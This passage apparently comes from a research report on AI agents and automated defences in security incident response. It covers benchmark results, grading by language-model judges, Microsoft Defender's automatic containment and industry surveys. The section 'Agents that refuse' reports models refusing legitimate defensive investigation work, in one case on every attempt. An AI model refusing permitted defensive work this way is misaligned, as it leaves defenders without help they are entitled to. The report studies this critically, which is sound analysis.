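One of SecRespond's machines is a Windows server that staff can reach over the internet through remote desktop. An attacker guessed the weak password of a helpdesk account, then gained full control through a system service whose settings ordinary users could change. The attacker then stole credentials and installed a disguised service and a scheduled task to keep access. The security product raised seven alerts, all about activity after the attacker got in.

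Nearly every model found the disguised service, the scheduled task and the stolen credentials, but nearly all missed how the attacker got in, because that evidence was only in the event logs on the disk. A typical plan therefore removed the hidden software but left the helpdesk password and the badly protected service unchanged. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing those two weaknesses.

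Suppose the organisation carries out the typical plan on a Friday afternoon:

1. Staff remove the disguised service and the scheduled task, and the alerts stop.
2. The organisation closes the incident and puts the server back into normal use.
3. On Saturday, the attacker signs in with the same helpdesk password. Since the password is valid, this may look like ordinary work.
4. The attacker uses the same unprotected service to regain full control and installs new hidden software, perhaps under a different name.

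The organisation is arguably worse off than before step 1, because it now believes the server is clean, while the attacker knows somebody is looking. Human approval might not have helped, because every action in the plan was correct and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. The plan left out a necessary action, and a reviewer would notice this only by asking how the attacker got in.

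### Grading by language model

A repair plan can be correctly worded in many ways, so a program can't mark it by simple comparison. Wang and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro score each report against the experts' checklist, then averaged the three scores. Scoring against the checklist is easier than judging a plan from scratch, because the checklist already contains the answers.

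Any two of these judges gave identical scores on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. A security expert also marked a sample covering 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores differed from theirs by only 0.15 points on average, and the judges were slightly stricter. All three judges were also among the 23 models tested, but none noticeably favoured models from its own family. This is fairly good evidence that the scores reflect the checklist, though it depends on one expert.

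Amouyal and colleagues similarly checked 100 of their judge's decisions and agreed with 98. Garg and colleagues considered a single judgement too noisy, so they averaged nine, three from each of three models.

Begimher and colleagues tried using a language model to match the agent's findings to the expected ones, but people often disagreed with its decisions. They switched to ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording by the longest sequence of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, allowing gaps. A score above 0.42 counts as a match. They chose that threshold to agree with human markers, and it did so 91.3% of the time.

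This method can badly misjudge individual sentences. Suppose the expected finding is "The attacker copied files from the payroll folder" and the agent writes "The attacker copied no files from the payroll folder". All eight expected words appear in order, so the score is about 0.94 and the opposite conclusion counts as correct. A paraphrase such as "Someone exfiltrated salary data" shares no words with the expected finding and counts as a miss.

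No method of grading a written plan can establish that the repair works. For example, a judge can confirm that the plan says to restart a service, but not that the service will start.

### Agents that refuse

Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate one of SecRespond's ten machines, which a self-spreading malicious program had infected. It refused on every attempt and produced no report. Wang and colleagues left that machine out of the model's average, so the reported 72.4% covers only nine machines. If the refusal counted as zero, the average would fall to about 65%, and Opus 4.7 would drop from first place to seventh.

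Zero is the more realistic score for a refused attempt if an organisation relies on the agent during an attack. Models refuse because developers train them not to help attackers, and investigating an attack involves much of the same material. Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts at the defensive questions in BOTS v1. An organisation would need a person or a second model ready to take over.

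The same model can also perform differently from one week to the next. Kassianik and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on BOTS v1, before and after OpenAI verified their account, and its score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. They could not tell whether the verification, a change in OpenAI's service or something else caused the drop. A customer could see a similar drop without changing anything.

### From a written plan to a live system

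SecRespond's agents worked on read-only copies of disks, so nothing they wrote could stop a service or alert an intruder. Their instructions for the Windows machines were nevertheless to assume that another agent would immediately run every command on a production server. They had to label each step as one that software could run automatically, could run only after approval, or must not run.

Choosing those labels well is close to the central problem of response without human approval. The marking scheme has no separate point for choosing them correctly, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the agents did so. The scheme does reduce a planning score to zero if the plan could destroy data or interrupt a service and includes no warning of this.

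A good plan can still go wrong in execution. On one machine, the attacker got in because an automation server gave anonymous visitors administrator rights. Removing those rights is clearly correct, but it also cuts off any legitimate program that relied on them, and the models' plans rarely covered this risk. A person who knew the company might remember such a program, while an agent that acted immediately would discover it when something stopped working. A live intruder can also react to the first step before the second one runs. Only tests with active attackers, such as the cyber ranges, can show this.

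None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, the models that compromised Zero Energy. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 are also missing. The newest models in SecRespond include Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the newest in LEGION include two versions of GPT-5.6. Garg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, but only on writing detection rules.

Current models would probably score higher. On SecRespond, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.5% on detection and 56.4% on planning, while Opus 4.7 scored 79.0% and 65.7%. The gap between finding problems and planning repairs stayed at about 13 points. However, Kimi K2.6 scored lower on planning than K2.5.

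## Deployed systems: what vendors document and report

Some security software already cuts off machines and accounts on live networks without human approval. Microsoft Defender is a useful example because its documentation is public. According to Microsoft, Defender combines specialised models, including graph models, decision trees and small language models, and selects from a short list of response actions. It differs considerably from the agents in the benchmarks, which use a large language model to choose each search. Defender's response actions are at L3 on the five-level scale because the software acts and people review the result afterwards.

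Microsoft sells the product and supplies nearly all the evidence about it, so its documentation is a good source on what the software may do but a weaker one on how often the software is right.

### Automatic attack disruption step by step

Microsoft calls this function automatic attack disruption. In October 2023, it extended the function to customers who use only Defender for Endpoint, the part of the product that protects individual machines.

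Defender first correlates signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. In the example of the accounts clerk, the 3 a.m. sign-in would be one signal. If the clerk had opened a suspicious email the day before, and the account then tried to reach a dozen servers it had never used, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for all three. Correlation raises precision in the same way as the investigation step in the earlier calculation, which raised it from 9% to 91%.

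Next, Defender identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls and is using to spread. It can get this wrong even when the attack is real. For example, an administrator who happened to be working on the same server might look like part of the intrusion.

The third step is the response action. The main ones differ in where the block takes effect.

| Action | Where the block takes effect | Main limit |
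|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | On other machines running Defender, which refuse traffic to and from the suspect machine | Machines without Defender can still communicate with it |
| Isolate a device (preview) | On the suspect machine itself | The suspect machine must run Defender |
| Contain a user | On machines running Defender | The account stays active in the organisation's directory |
| Disable a user | In the directory | Stops all legitimate use of the account too |

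trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a post on a security practitioner's blog, gives the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop. Containing it achieves nothing useful until it returns to a network with other Defender machines, while isolation works anywhere. For servers that the whole network depends on, such as domain controllers (which check passwords), Defender blocks only certain kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. In the terms of the cost rule, this reduces $C$, the cost of a wrong action.

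Defender then adds an "Attack Disruption" tag and a yellow banner to the incident and records the action in a central log. It also emails staff who have subscribed to incident notifications. If nobody has subscribed, the organisation may first learn of an overnight containment when a locked-out user reports it.

Staff can undo an action by releasing the account or machine, though Microsoft warns that an early release could let the attacker resume. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft warns that it could mistakenly re-enable a disabled account during an attack.

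### What the 99% standard means

Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, by which it means the detector's precision. At exactly 99%, one detection in a hundred would be wrong. To meet that standard, the detector at the 1,000-computer firm would have needed a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

If the figure applies to a particular alarm, the argument for acting at once is strong. With $p = 0.99$, the cost rule favours acting without approval whenever

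$$C < \frac{0.99}{0.01}\,L = 99L$$

With the earlier illustrative costs, even the production server qualifies under the rule. A wrong action there costs four times the loss that immediate action averts, well below the rule's limit of 99 times.

However, an average of 99% across all customers doesn't guarantee 99% for each one. If ten of a detector's 1,000 actions in a month are wrong, all ten could be at one company whose administrators work in an unusual way. trackr.live describes the figure as a design target and says the real error rate depends on the normal activity on each customer's network.

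The standard also applies to detections, not to each account or machine that Defender contains. If Defender responds to a real incident by containing twelve accounts, and one belongs to an innocent administrator, the detection could still count as correct.

It is also difficult to decide which detections were right. To do so, Microsoft combines machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and experts' classification of incidents. The first two resemble the evidence that triggered the action, so unusual but legitimate work that misled the detector could also mislead the check. The experts should catch some of these cases, but Microsoft doesn't say what share of them they examine.

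Precision measured on past attacks also does not account for an intruder who deliberately imitates an attack to trigger containment. A researcher did this in work by the SANS Institute, according to a summary on daily.dev.

Microsoft doesn't report recall. A system can reach very high precision by acting only in the clearest cases and leaving the rest to analysts. That is a sensible design for software that acts alone, but customers can't infer from the 99% figure how many attacks Defender will stop.

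Microsoft's *defender news*, a collection of product announcements, reports that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month. If each disruption is one detection, even a 1% error rate would mean about 680 mistaken disruptions a month across all customers. At 99.9% precision, there would be about 68. Microsoft also says these disruptions protect 580,000 devices from encryption. That figure must be an estimate, since nobody can count the devices that attackers would otherwise have encrypted.

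To keep a faulty detector from reaching everyone at once, Microsoft first runs new detectors in audit mode, where they record detections without acting on them, and then releases the detectors gradually.

### What is on by default

According to a practitioner's guide by Appel, attack disruption is on by default once an organisation has installed and configured the necessary products. Most customers therefore authorise it by not changing the default setting.

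Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can exempt particular user accounts, device groups and IP addresses from Defender's automatic responses, though Microsoft recommends against doing so. To opt out completely, a customer has to open a support case and explain the decision. The customer then still receives alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action.

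The automation level set for each group of devices could easily mislead an administrator. Three of the five levels have names beginning "Semi - require approval". Microsoft states that attack disruption can act at these levels without manual approval, although it elsewhere describes the strictest, "require approval for all folders", as requiring approval for all remediation actions. An organisation that chose that level might reasonably believe that a person would approve every containment. Only "No automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation.

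For each asset, the documented settings for attack disruption allow either automatic action or none, with no option to approve individual actions. This fits Microsoft's argument that approval is too slow, but under the cost rule, approving each action would be better for a server with a high $C$ and an analyst on duty.

trackr.live recommends that the business, and not just the SOC, decide which machines to exempt, such as a tablet in an operating theatre. It also warns about a second list. Customers can name programs and network destinations that an isolated machine may still reach, and automatic isolation follows the same list as manual isolation. If an analyst added a generous exception years ago for one awkward case, an intruder on an automatically isolated machine might be able to use it too.

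### Restricting accounts before an attacker uses them

Microsoft's predictive shielding, launched in November 2025, extends attack disruption to accounts and machines that the attacker doesn't yet control. It is one of the few products in which a forecast leads directly to a response.

Defender begins its forecast only after it has detected an attack. According to Microsoft, the software places the attacker's activity on a map of the organisation's machines, accounts, permissions and weaknesses. It works out what the attacker could reach from there, then uses past incidents and known attackers' habits to predict the most likely paths.

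It can respond in three ways. It can stop machines from restarting in Safe Mode, which attackers use to get around security software. It can harden Group Policy, which administrators use to send settings to many Windows machines at once. It can also contain users whose credentials the attacker may be able to steal.

Suppose a technician signed in to the clerk's laptop last week and left credentials on it. When an intruder takes over the laptop, attack disruption might contain the clerk's account, and predictive shielding might contain the technician's. Containment under predictive shielding is weaker because Defender blocks new sessions but doesn't end existing ones. The technician could finish a repair in progress but could not sign in to another server. If the intruder had already opened a session as the technician, that session would also continue.

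Predictive shielding restricts uncompromised accounts by design, so a mistake means restricting an account that the attacker would never have used. Microsoft says the confidence principles behind attack disruption also apply to predictive shielding, but it doesn't explain how to measure 99% precision for such a forecast. An attacker who tries the account and fails leaves a record, but if nobody tries it, the restriction may have deterred an attack or may have inconvenienced the account's user needlessly.

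Microsoft has not published a test of these forecasts comparable to those of EPSS.

### Isolation, vulnerability shielding and what has shipped

Defender's automatic device isolation entered preview in May 2026. trackr.live describes two practical problems besides the limits on manual isolation. If a laptop is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so the laptop could lose its connection long after the evidence against it appeared. And a machine that sends all its traffic through a company VPN can't reach Defender's service once it is isolated, which would make it harder to release remotely.

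Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026), published on 17 November, describes a newer, temporary protection for machines that still lack a patch. A shield limits who can connect to the vulnerable machine or tightens permissions on it, and expires after staff install the patch. Microsoft found that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patches remained open for more than five days.

The software's authority depends on when it acts. Before an attack, an agent proposes a shield and a person must approve it. During an attack, attack disruption applies shields automatically by default. The cost rule supports this division, because waiting for approval does little harm when no intruder is present. Shields also extend automatic action beyond the workstations that Defender can isolate, and Microsoft gives the example of a database server.

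Before staff approve a shield, the agent simulates it against 90 days of the organisation's real activity. This should reveal most connections the shield would break, but it would miss a program that runs once a year, such as one that prepares employees' tax statements. During an attack, Defender also uses records of normal activity to preserve established traffic where possible, so rare but legitimate connections are probably at risk then too.

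| Function | Latest known status | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Containing devices and users, disabling users | Generally available | No |
| The same for accounts in Okta and Amazon's cloud | Preview | No |
| Containing users on a forecast | Generally available since March 2026 | No |
| Hardening Group Policy and Safe Mode on a forecast | Preview | No |
| Isolating workstations | Preview | No |
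| Vulnerability shields during an attack | Preview since November 2026 | No |
| Vulnerability shields before an attack | Preview since November 2026 | Yes |

The date for forecast-based user containment comes from Microsoft's release notes. The status of isolation is less certain. Microsoft still listed it as a preview in June 2026, and Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026) contains no later entry announcing general availability, but its collection of update notices is incomplete.

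Preview features act on customers' live networks, and both of Microsoft's main case reports from 2026 depend on one. In its documentation for predictive shielding, Microsoft warns that it may substantially change the product before commercial release and gives no warranties about the information provided.

### Five days at an educational institution

In March 2026, Microsoft described a ransomware attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. The attacker already controlled one account with full administrative rights over the network, and Microsoft could not determine how the attacker had gained control of it.

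On the first day the attacker explored the network, and Defender raised alerts. On the second day the attacker obtained several more privileged accounts. Attack disruption restricted five compromised accounts, which blocked thousands of sign-in and access attempts and slowed the attack considerably.

It did not end the attack, because the attacker still held other privileged accounts. On the fifth day the attacker used them to send out a policy that switched off parts of Defender, and about ten minutes later tried to distribute ransomware the same way. By then predictive shielding had temporarily stopped devices from accepting new policies, and the ransomware encrypted no devices that way. The attacker was also sending ransomware directly to machines over the network, and encrypted some of them before a second round of disruption restricted more than a dozen compromised accounts and other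 assets.

Microsoft reports that Defender protected about 97% of the devices that the attacker tried to encrypt. It doesn't say how many were encrypted, but it says the 97% was 700 devices, which implies about 22. Two other figures don't fit easily with the claim that the network was already hardened when the ransomware policy arrived. The hardening protected only about 85% of devices against the earlier policy, so some of the other 15% may have lost part of their protection. Microsoft also says that 700 devices applied the hardening and blocked the malicious policy "within approximately 3 hours", but not how many had done so after ten minutes.

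The case supports this one forecast well. Defender treated the attempt to switch off security software as a sign that ransomware would follow by the same route, and it did. When software blocks something in advance, there is usually no evidence that it would have happened, but here the attacker's failed attempt provided that evidence.

The case gives less support to the claim that people are too slow. Three days passed between the first disruption and the ransomware, so an analyst would have had ample time to approve further containment if the investigation had identified the other accounts. Microsoft doesn't say what the institution's staff did in those three days. Automatic action probably mattered most in the final ten minutes.

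Microsoft also does not report the effect on legitimate users. The privileged accounts that Defender restricted presumably included some belonging to real administrators, who would have needed them to deal with the attack. Stopping new policies on 700 devices would also have blocked any legitimate changes that administrators tried to make. This disruption may have been minor compared with mass encryption, but the report gives no way to estimate it.

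### 128 seconds at QNET

The second case, published in August 2026, involved a single workstation at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. Microsoft gives the times to the second.

| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | A user opens a malicious file, which downloads more code | – |
| 09:23:20 | The code runs, and two detectors raise alerts | 0 |
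| 09:25:02 | Defender selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation playbook starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

Defender took 102 seconds to correlate and assess the alerts and another 26 to start and complete the isolation. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the machine and no attempt to spread, before or after isolation. The incident was already contained when QNET's analyst took over.

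The 128 seconds run from the first alert. If the user opened the file at 08:30, the attacker's code was on the machine for about 55 minutes before isolation. If the user opened it at 09:22, the delay was about three and a half minutes. Another part of the same report says the file was opened at about 09:23:20, which doesn't match the timeline. Microsoft says elsewhere that Defender stops ransomware attacks in an average of 30 seconds, but doesn't say what starts the count.

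Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person to approve the isolation "could have been the difference" between containing the intrusion early and letting the attacker steal credentials. This is plausible but untested. If approval had taken ten minutes, the isolation would have come about twelve minutes after the first alert. Whether that would have been too late depends on what the attacker intended to do next, which is unknown because the isolation happened first.

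Press coverage dramatized the attack without adding evidence. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian-language article *128 секунд до катастрофы. Microsoft Defender остановил вымогателей в последний момент* that Defender stopped extortionists at the last moment. Microsoft's timeline includes no ransom demand or encryption, and the company doesn't say what the second stage of the attack would have done.

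The only legitimate user known to have lost access was the person at the workstation. Microsoft doesn't say how long the isolation lasted or whether it interrupted any work. The machine was compromised, so the lost access resulted from correct containment. The cost rule excludes it because an analyst would have cut off access anyway.

### The same isolation under other vendors' rules

Three other security companies document ways for their own products to isolate a machine through Defender, but they differ in who or what authorizes the isolation.

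Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes an automation that responds when Defender detects a high-severity infection. Customers can set it to isolate the machine immediately or wait for an administrator's approval. Palo Alto Networks supplies a playbook that isolates the machines the customer names. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint GCC* adds a menu command that isolates a machine only when a person selects it.

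| Product | What starts the isolation | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's attack disruption | A correlated incident that meets the 99% standard | No; customers can only exclude assets |
| Check Point | A high-severity infection | The customer chooses |
| Palo Alto Networks | A playbook with a list of machines | Depends on how the customer uses the playbook |
| Cisco | A person's menu selection | Yes |

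Vendors document these functions as already available. Check Point's option shows that approval for each isolation is technically easy to offer, so leaving it out of attack disruption was a design choice.

Check Point's trigger deserves more caution than Microsoft's because an alert can be rated high-severity even when it is probably false. A customer who turned on immediate isolation for every high-severity alert would be relying on Defender's ordinary detectors, and Microsoft's 99% standard for attack disruption doesn't necessarily apply to those detectors.

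### Missing error rates

None of these four vendors reports how often its software has wrongly contained a machine or an account. trackr.live notes that Microsoft has published no false-positive rates for attack disruption as a whole, and calls the company's case reports anecdotes. Some vendors publish error rates from tests, as Amazon did with SIR-Bench, but those tests used prepared cases, in which a wrong verdict disconnected no one.

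Vendors' case reports can't establish how often their software is wrong. A vendor has an obvious reason to describe an attack its software stopped, but little reason to describe disabling a legitimate user's account by mistake. Even many accurate success stories would be compatible with an error rate of either 0.1% or 10%.

They also lack a comparison group. The closest is an incident in which an organisation had Defender on some of its domain controllers and another company's product on the rest. Microsoft reports that attack disruption saved the first group and that the attacker encrypted the second. Both groups faced the same attacker, so this is more informative than an ordinary success story. But it is one incident that Microsoft selected, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as whether anyone had turned on automatic response in the other product.

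Microsoft could probably measure the benefits and errors of automatic action much better with data it already has. A detector in audit mode identifies attacks without acting on them, so comparing those incidents with similar ones after the detector's release would show how much damage automatic action prevents. Records of why staff released each machine, and how long that took, would show how often machines were wrongly contained and for how long.

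Customers can check only their own experience. Defender keeps a searchable record of every disruption across an organisation, so staff can review each one and count the mistakes. The numbers are usually too small to test a claim of 99%. A company with no mistakes in 20 disruptions could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an error rate above about 14%. To rule out an error rate above 1%, it would need $n$ disruptions in a row without a mistake, where

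$$0.99^n < 0.05$$

The smallest such $n$ is 299. At 68,000 disruptions a month, Microsoft passes that number in a little over three hours, but a small company might never reach it.

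## Surveys: how much authority organisations grant

Documentation shows what security software can do, but customers decide how much authority to grant it. Surveys are the main evidence about those decisions. Security vendors paid for or sponsored most of these surveys, and respondents described their own organisations from memory.

### What AI users allow

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown. The research firm ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which employs Kohgadai as a marketing director and sells software that investigates alerts. Of the respondents, 40% run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have ruled it out.

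The 40% amount to about 100 people, and the figures on authority describe only them.

| What the AI may do | Share of AI users | Share of all 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage alerts in read-only mode | 13% | 5% |
| Recommend actions that a person carries out | 44% | 18% |
| Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% | 12% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions automatically as well | 13% | 5% |

In total, 43% of users, or about 17% of everyone surveyed, allow some automatic action. Vectra AI writes that "only 30% auto-execute even low-risk actions", but this leaves out the 13% who also allow medium-risk actions. No respondent grants full unsupervised autonomy.

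With only about 100 users, the 43% could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, even if ViB had picked them at random. Kohgadai also doesn't define "low-risk", which one firm might take to mean ending a session and another isolating a laptop.

In a separate question, 57% of users said that a person must review every verdict before the alert is closed. The share who never let the AI act is also 57% (13% plus 44%), but the two groups aren't necessarily the same people. A rule requiring review before closure also doesn't require a person to approve the action beforehand. If software disabled the accounts clerk's account at 3 a.m. and an analyst reviewed the case at 9 a.m. before closing it, the firm would belong to the 57% even though nobody had approved the action.

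Senior analysts check a sample of verdicts at 40% of users' organisations, while 32% test the software on labelled cases or in simulated attacks. The vendor's accuracy figures are relied on by 19%, and 5% have no formal process for checking verdicts. Users could name more than one method, so these groups may overlap.

### Agreement with analysts

ViB also asked how often the AI's verdicts match what an experienced analyst would conclude. Among users, 30% said at least 90% of the time, 44% said 70% to 89%, and 22% said 50% to 69%. The other 4% don't measure it.

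As with Simbian's claim of 95% accuracy, high agreement means little if most alerts are false, because software that dismissed every alert would still usually agree with the analysts. Agreement on the alerts that analysts judged real would be a much better guide to whether the software should act.

If 43% of users allow automatic action and only 30% report agreement of 90% or more, then at least 13% allow automatic action with lower or unmeasured agreement. Some organisations therefore grant authority without strong evidence that the verdicts are right. This may still be reasonable, because under the cost rule isolating a laptop can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false, and agreement may be higher on the alerts that trigger an action.

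The survey also gives some indication of how much of the delay comes from approval, which the vendors' figures on attackers' speed don't show. The median alert waits 23 minutes before an analyst picks it up, and the median investigation takes about 45 minutes. Those two stages alone take longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes. AI users said the software had cut investigation time by about a third on average. Software could therefore remove much of the delay without authority to act, although ViB's published figures don't include how long approval takes.

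### Different options, different answers

*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from Darktrace, another security vendor, gives a much lower figure for automatic action. Its commissioned survey covered 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Only 14% said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including taking some remediation actions, while 70% said it can act with human approval and 13% said it only recommends actions.

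Part of the gap between 14% and 43% comes from the denominators. Darktrace's 14% is a share of all respondents, and the comparable ViB figure is 17%. These two figures are close partly by luck, though, because only 2% of Darktrace's respondents said AI plays no role in their SOC's decisions, while 60% of ViB's weren't yet running it.

The surveys also offered different answer options. A firm that lets software end suspicious sessions automatically but requires approval to isolate a server would fall among the 30% in ViB's survey who automate low-risk actions. In Darktrace's survey, it could reasonably choose either "high" or "medium" autonomy. None of ViB's four categories covers the most common answer in Darktrace's survey, which was that software carries out an action once a person approves it.

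Answers also varied by job title, with 18% of chief information security officers (CISOs) reporting independent action, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that executives overestimate how advanced their organisations are. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because the executives and analysts work for different organisations. Most of Darktrace's respondents held leadership roles, so the overall 14% reflects the executives' view more than the analysts'.

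A third vendor, Kai, surveyed 500 CISOs about repairing weaknesses rather than containing attacks. Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that 32% allow automated remediation without human approval, but only 6% called their approach to managing weaknesses primarily machine-led. Many of the 32% probably automate a few routine repairs and leave most of the work to people. Respondents named lack of trust in automated decisions as the biggest barrier (52%, compared with 21% for budget).

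### Why adoption figures run from 1% to 79%

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2026* (2026) gives the lowest adoption figure, an estimated market penetration of 1% to 5% for "AI SOC agents". This is according to *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) by Dropzone AI, one of the vendors that Gartner, a research firm, lists in this category. The estimate covers only standalone agents that work across a customer's security tools. Gartner estimates a penetration of 20% to 50% for AI assistants built into existing products, and warns that many features sold as agents are really assistants.

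The highest figure comes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% of the practitioners have made them part of a defined SOC workflow. Another 43% use them outside one, so an analyst who occasionally asks a chatbot to explain a log entry would probably count as a user.

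Two surveys by the same research firm, Omdia, fall between these extremes but differ widely. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026), based on a survey that Google commissioned, found that 31% of 300 North American respondents had agentic AI in production. *The Dream Is Real*, which Splunk distributes, found that 65% of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals were using agentic AI in security operations. "In production" is a stricter test than "using", which may include pilots. The sponsor's interest doesn't explain the gap, because Google and Splunk both sell such software.

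Splunk also found that 6% of 650 CISOs had *fully deployed* agentic AI in security operations, according to *CISOs cautious as agentic AI adoption in security lags* (Salivio, 2026). The figure is rather old, since the fieldwork took place in July and August 2025, according to TechIntelPro.

Two other surveys include people who are only trying AI or planning to use it. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) cites a Gartner survey in which 42% of security leaders were piloting or using AI agents for detection and response. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 78% of practitioners actively use AI for cybersecurity. But all 536 respondents said their organisations were implementing AI or planning to, so the sample leaves out most organisations that have decided against it.

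| Share | What it counts | Who answered | Who paid or sponsored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Standalone AI SOC agents | Nobody; an analysts' estimate | Gartner | Dropzone AI |
| 6% | Agentic AI, fully deployed | 650 CISOs | Splunk | Salivio |
| 31% | Agentic AI in production | 300 SOC managers and practitioners | Google | DeMattia and Gruber |
| 40% | AI running in the SOC | 250 leaders and practitioners | Prophet Security | Kohgadai |
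| 42% | AI agents, in use or on trial | Security leaders | Gartner | Gartner |
| 65% | Agentic AI in use | 400 IT and security professionals | Splunk | Omdia |
| 67% | Agentic AI among the security tools | 1,540 people, mostly leaders | Darktrace | Darktrace |
| 78% | Any active use of AI for security | 536 people at organisations using or planning AI | Backslash Security | Bromiley |
| 79% | Any AI or machine-learning tool | 444 practitioners | Horizon3.ai | Crowley |

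None of these figures measures how much authority agents have, because an organisation could use an agent every day and never let it change anything. Mitra's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale* reports that in Splunk's own research, 84% of organisations call their approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous, even though 65% use agentic AI.

Mitra gives more prominence to the 56% who believe they can achieve a fully autonomous SOC within three years. Such expectations are probably too optimistic. In three consecutive surveys, Crowley found that more respondents planned to move their SOC to the cloud in the next year than had moved in the previous one.

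### Satisfaction and failures

Reports of success depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), 97% of 500 security professionals reported positive outcomes. Rapid7 sells managed security services and commissioned the survey. It discloses that 41% of the respondents were chief security officers or CISOs and only 3% were threat hunters or incident responders. The Hacker News (2026) reports on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which only about 10% said they were getting excellent value from AI. Both results could be true, because outcomes can be positive without the value being excellent.

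In Bromiley's survey, the share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. The most common complaints were false alarms, difficulty recognising new threats, and confident but wrong output. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse, because active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, giving more people the chance to see it fail.

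About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, so the two surveys aren't fully independent, though a vendor has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

Of the same respondents, 37% would trust AI to handle incident response without human involvement, but only 30% would trust it to confirm that a threat is real. At least 7% would therefore trust AI to respond to threats but not to confirm them. This is hard to justify, because whether a response is warranted depends on how likely the attack is to be real.

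Many organisations couldn't estimate that probability from their own records. Only 37% track the precision of their AI tools, 25% track recall and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. The most common measure, tracked by 45%, is the time and money saved on manual work, which could be high even if the software was missing attacks.

Interviews suggest why many practitioners are still reluctant to let language models make core security decisions. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Participants worried that analysts would rely on the models too much and miss real attacks. They were still keen to adopt the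 models, partly because competitive pressure left few alternatives. A sample of 25 can't show how common these views are, but the researchers work at universities and research institutes, not for a vendor.

### Automatic containment that nobody calls AI

On the five-level autonomy scale, Vectra AI places typical deployments at L1 to L2, with L3 emerging for narrow types of action. The surveys broadly agree. In ViB's survey, 57% of AI users keep the software at about L1, where it advises and a person acts. The other 43% allow some automatic action, which is L3, but mostly for low-risk actions. The most common answer in Darktrace's survey, action with human approval, is L2. Bromiley asked about all uses of AI in security, not just response, and found that 7% of AI users call their deployment "fully autonomous". The survey defined this as operating with very little oversight, which sounds close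 to L4.

The results differ when surveys ask about automation in general. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that 13% of organisations had fully integrated automated response, 66% had partially integrated it, and 15% had none. Playbooks were the most common way to automate the path from detection to response, at 76%, while 36% used machine learning.

The combined 79% is not the share of organisations at L3, because partial automation might only gather evidence, or prepare an isolation and wait for approval. Even "fully" seems to overstate the automation, since only 3% of respondents said they typically respond to confirmed threats within seconds. Even so, far more organisations report some automated response than say their AI acts alone.

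Respondents to such surveys can easily overlook built-in containment. Microsoft Defender's attack disruption, for example, is on by default and can isolate a laptop without human approval. A SOC manager whose new AI assistant only writes recommendations could still honestly tell ViB that AI recommends and people act, because the manager may think of Defender as antivirus software or may not know that the function is on. Lemon found that nearly 17% of respondents weren't sure whether their organisation used machine learning at all.

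The published results don't separate built-in containment from other uses of AI, so they probably understate how many organisations let software act at L3, though they don't show by how much. A more reliable survey would ask whether any software had isolated a machine or disabled an account in the past month before a person approved it, and how many of those actions staff later reversed as mistakes. Respondents could answer from their logs without deciding what counts as AI.

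## Incident and flaw reports: when automatic defence causes harm

Organisations rarely publish how many automatic actions their staff reversed as mistakes, so most public evidence of harm comes from accounts of single incidents and notices about flaws in security products. AI made the harmful decision in only some of these cases. In others, ordinary software spread a fault or people installed a patch that failed, and requiring human approval for each response action would have changed little.

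| Case | What took the harmful step | Would human approval have stopped it? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outage, November 2025 | Ordinary software distributing a faulty file | Unlikely | About three hours for most traffic, under six for everything |
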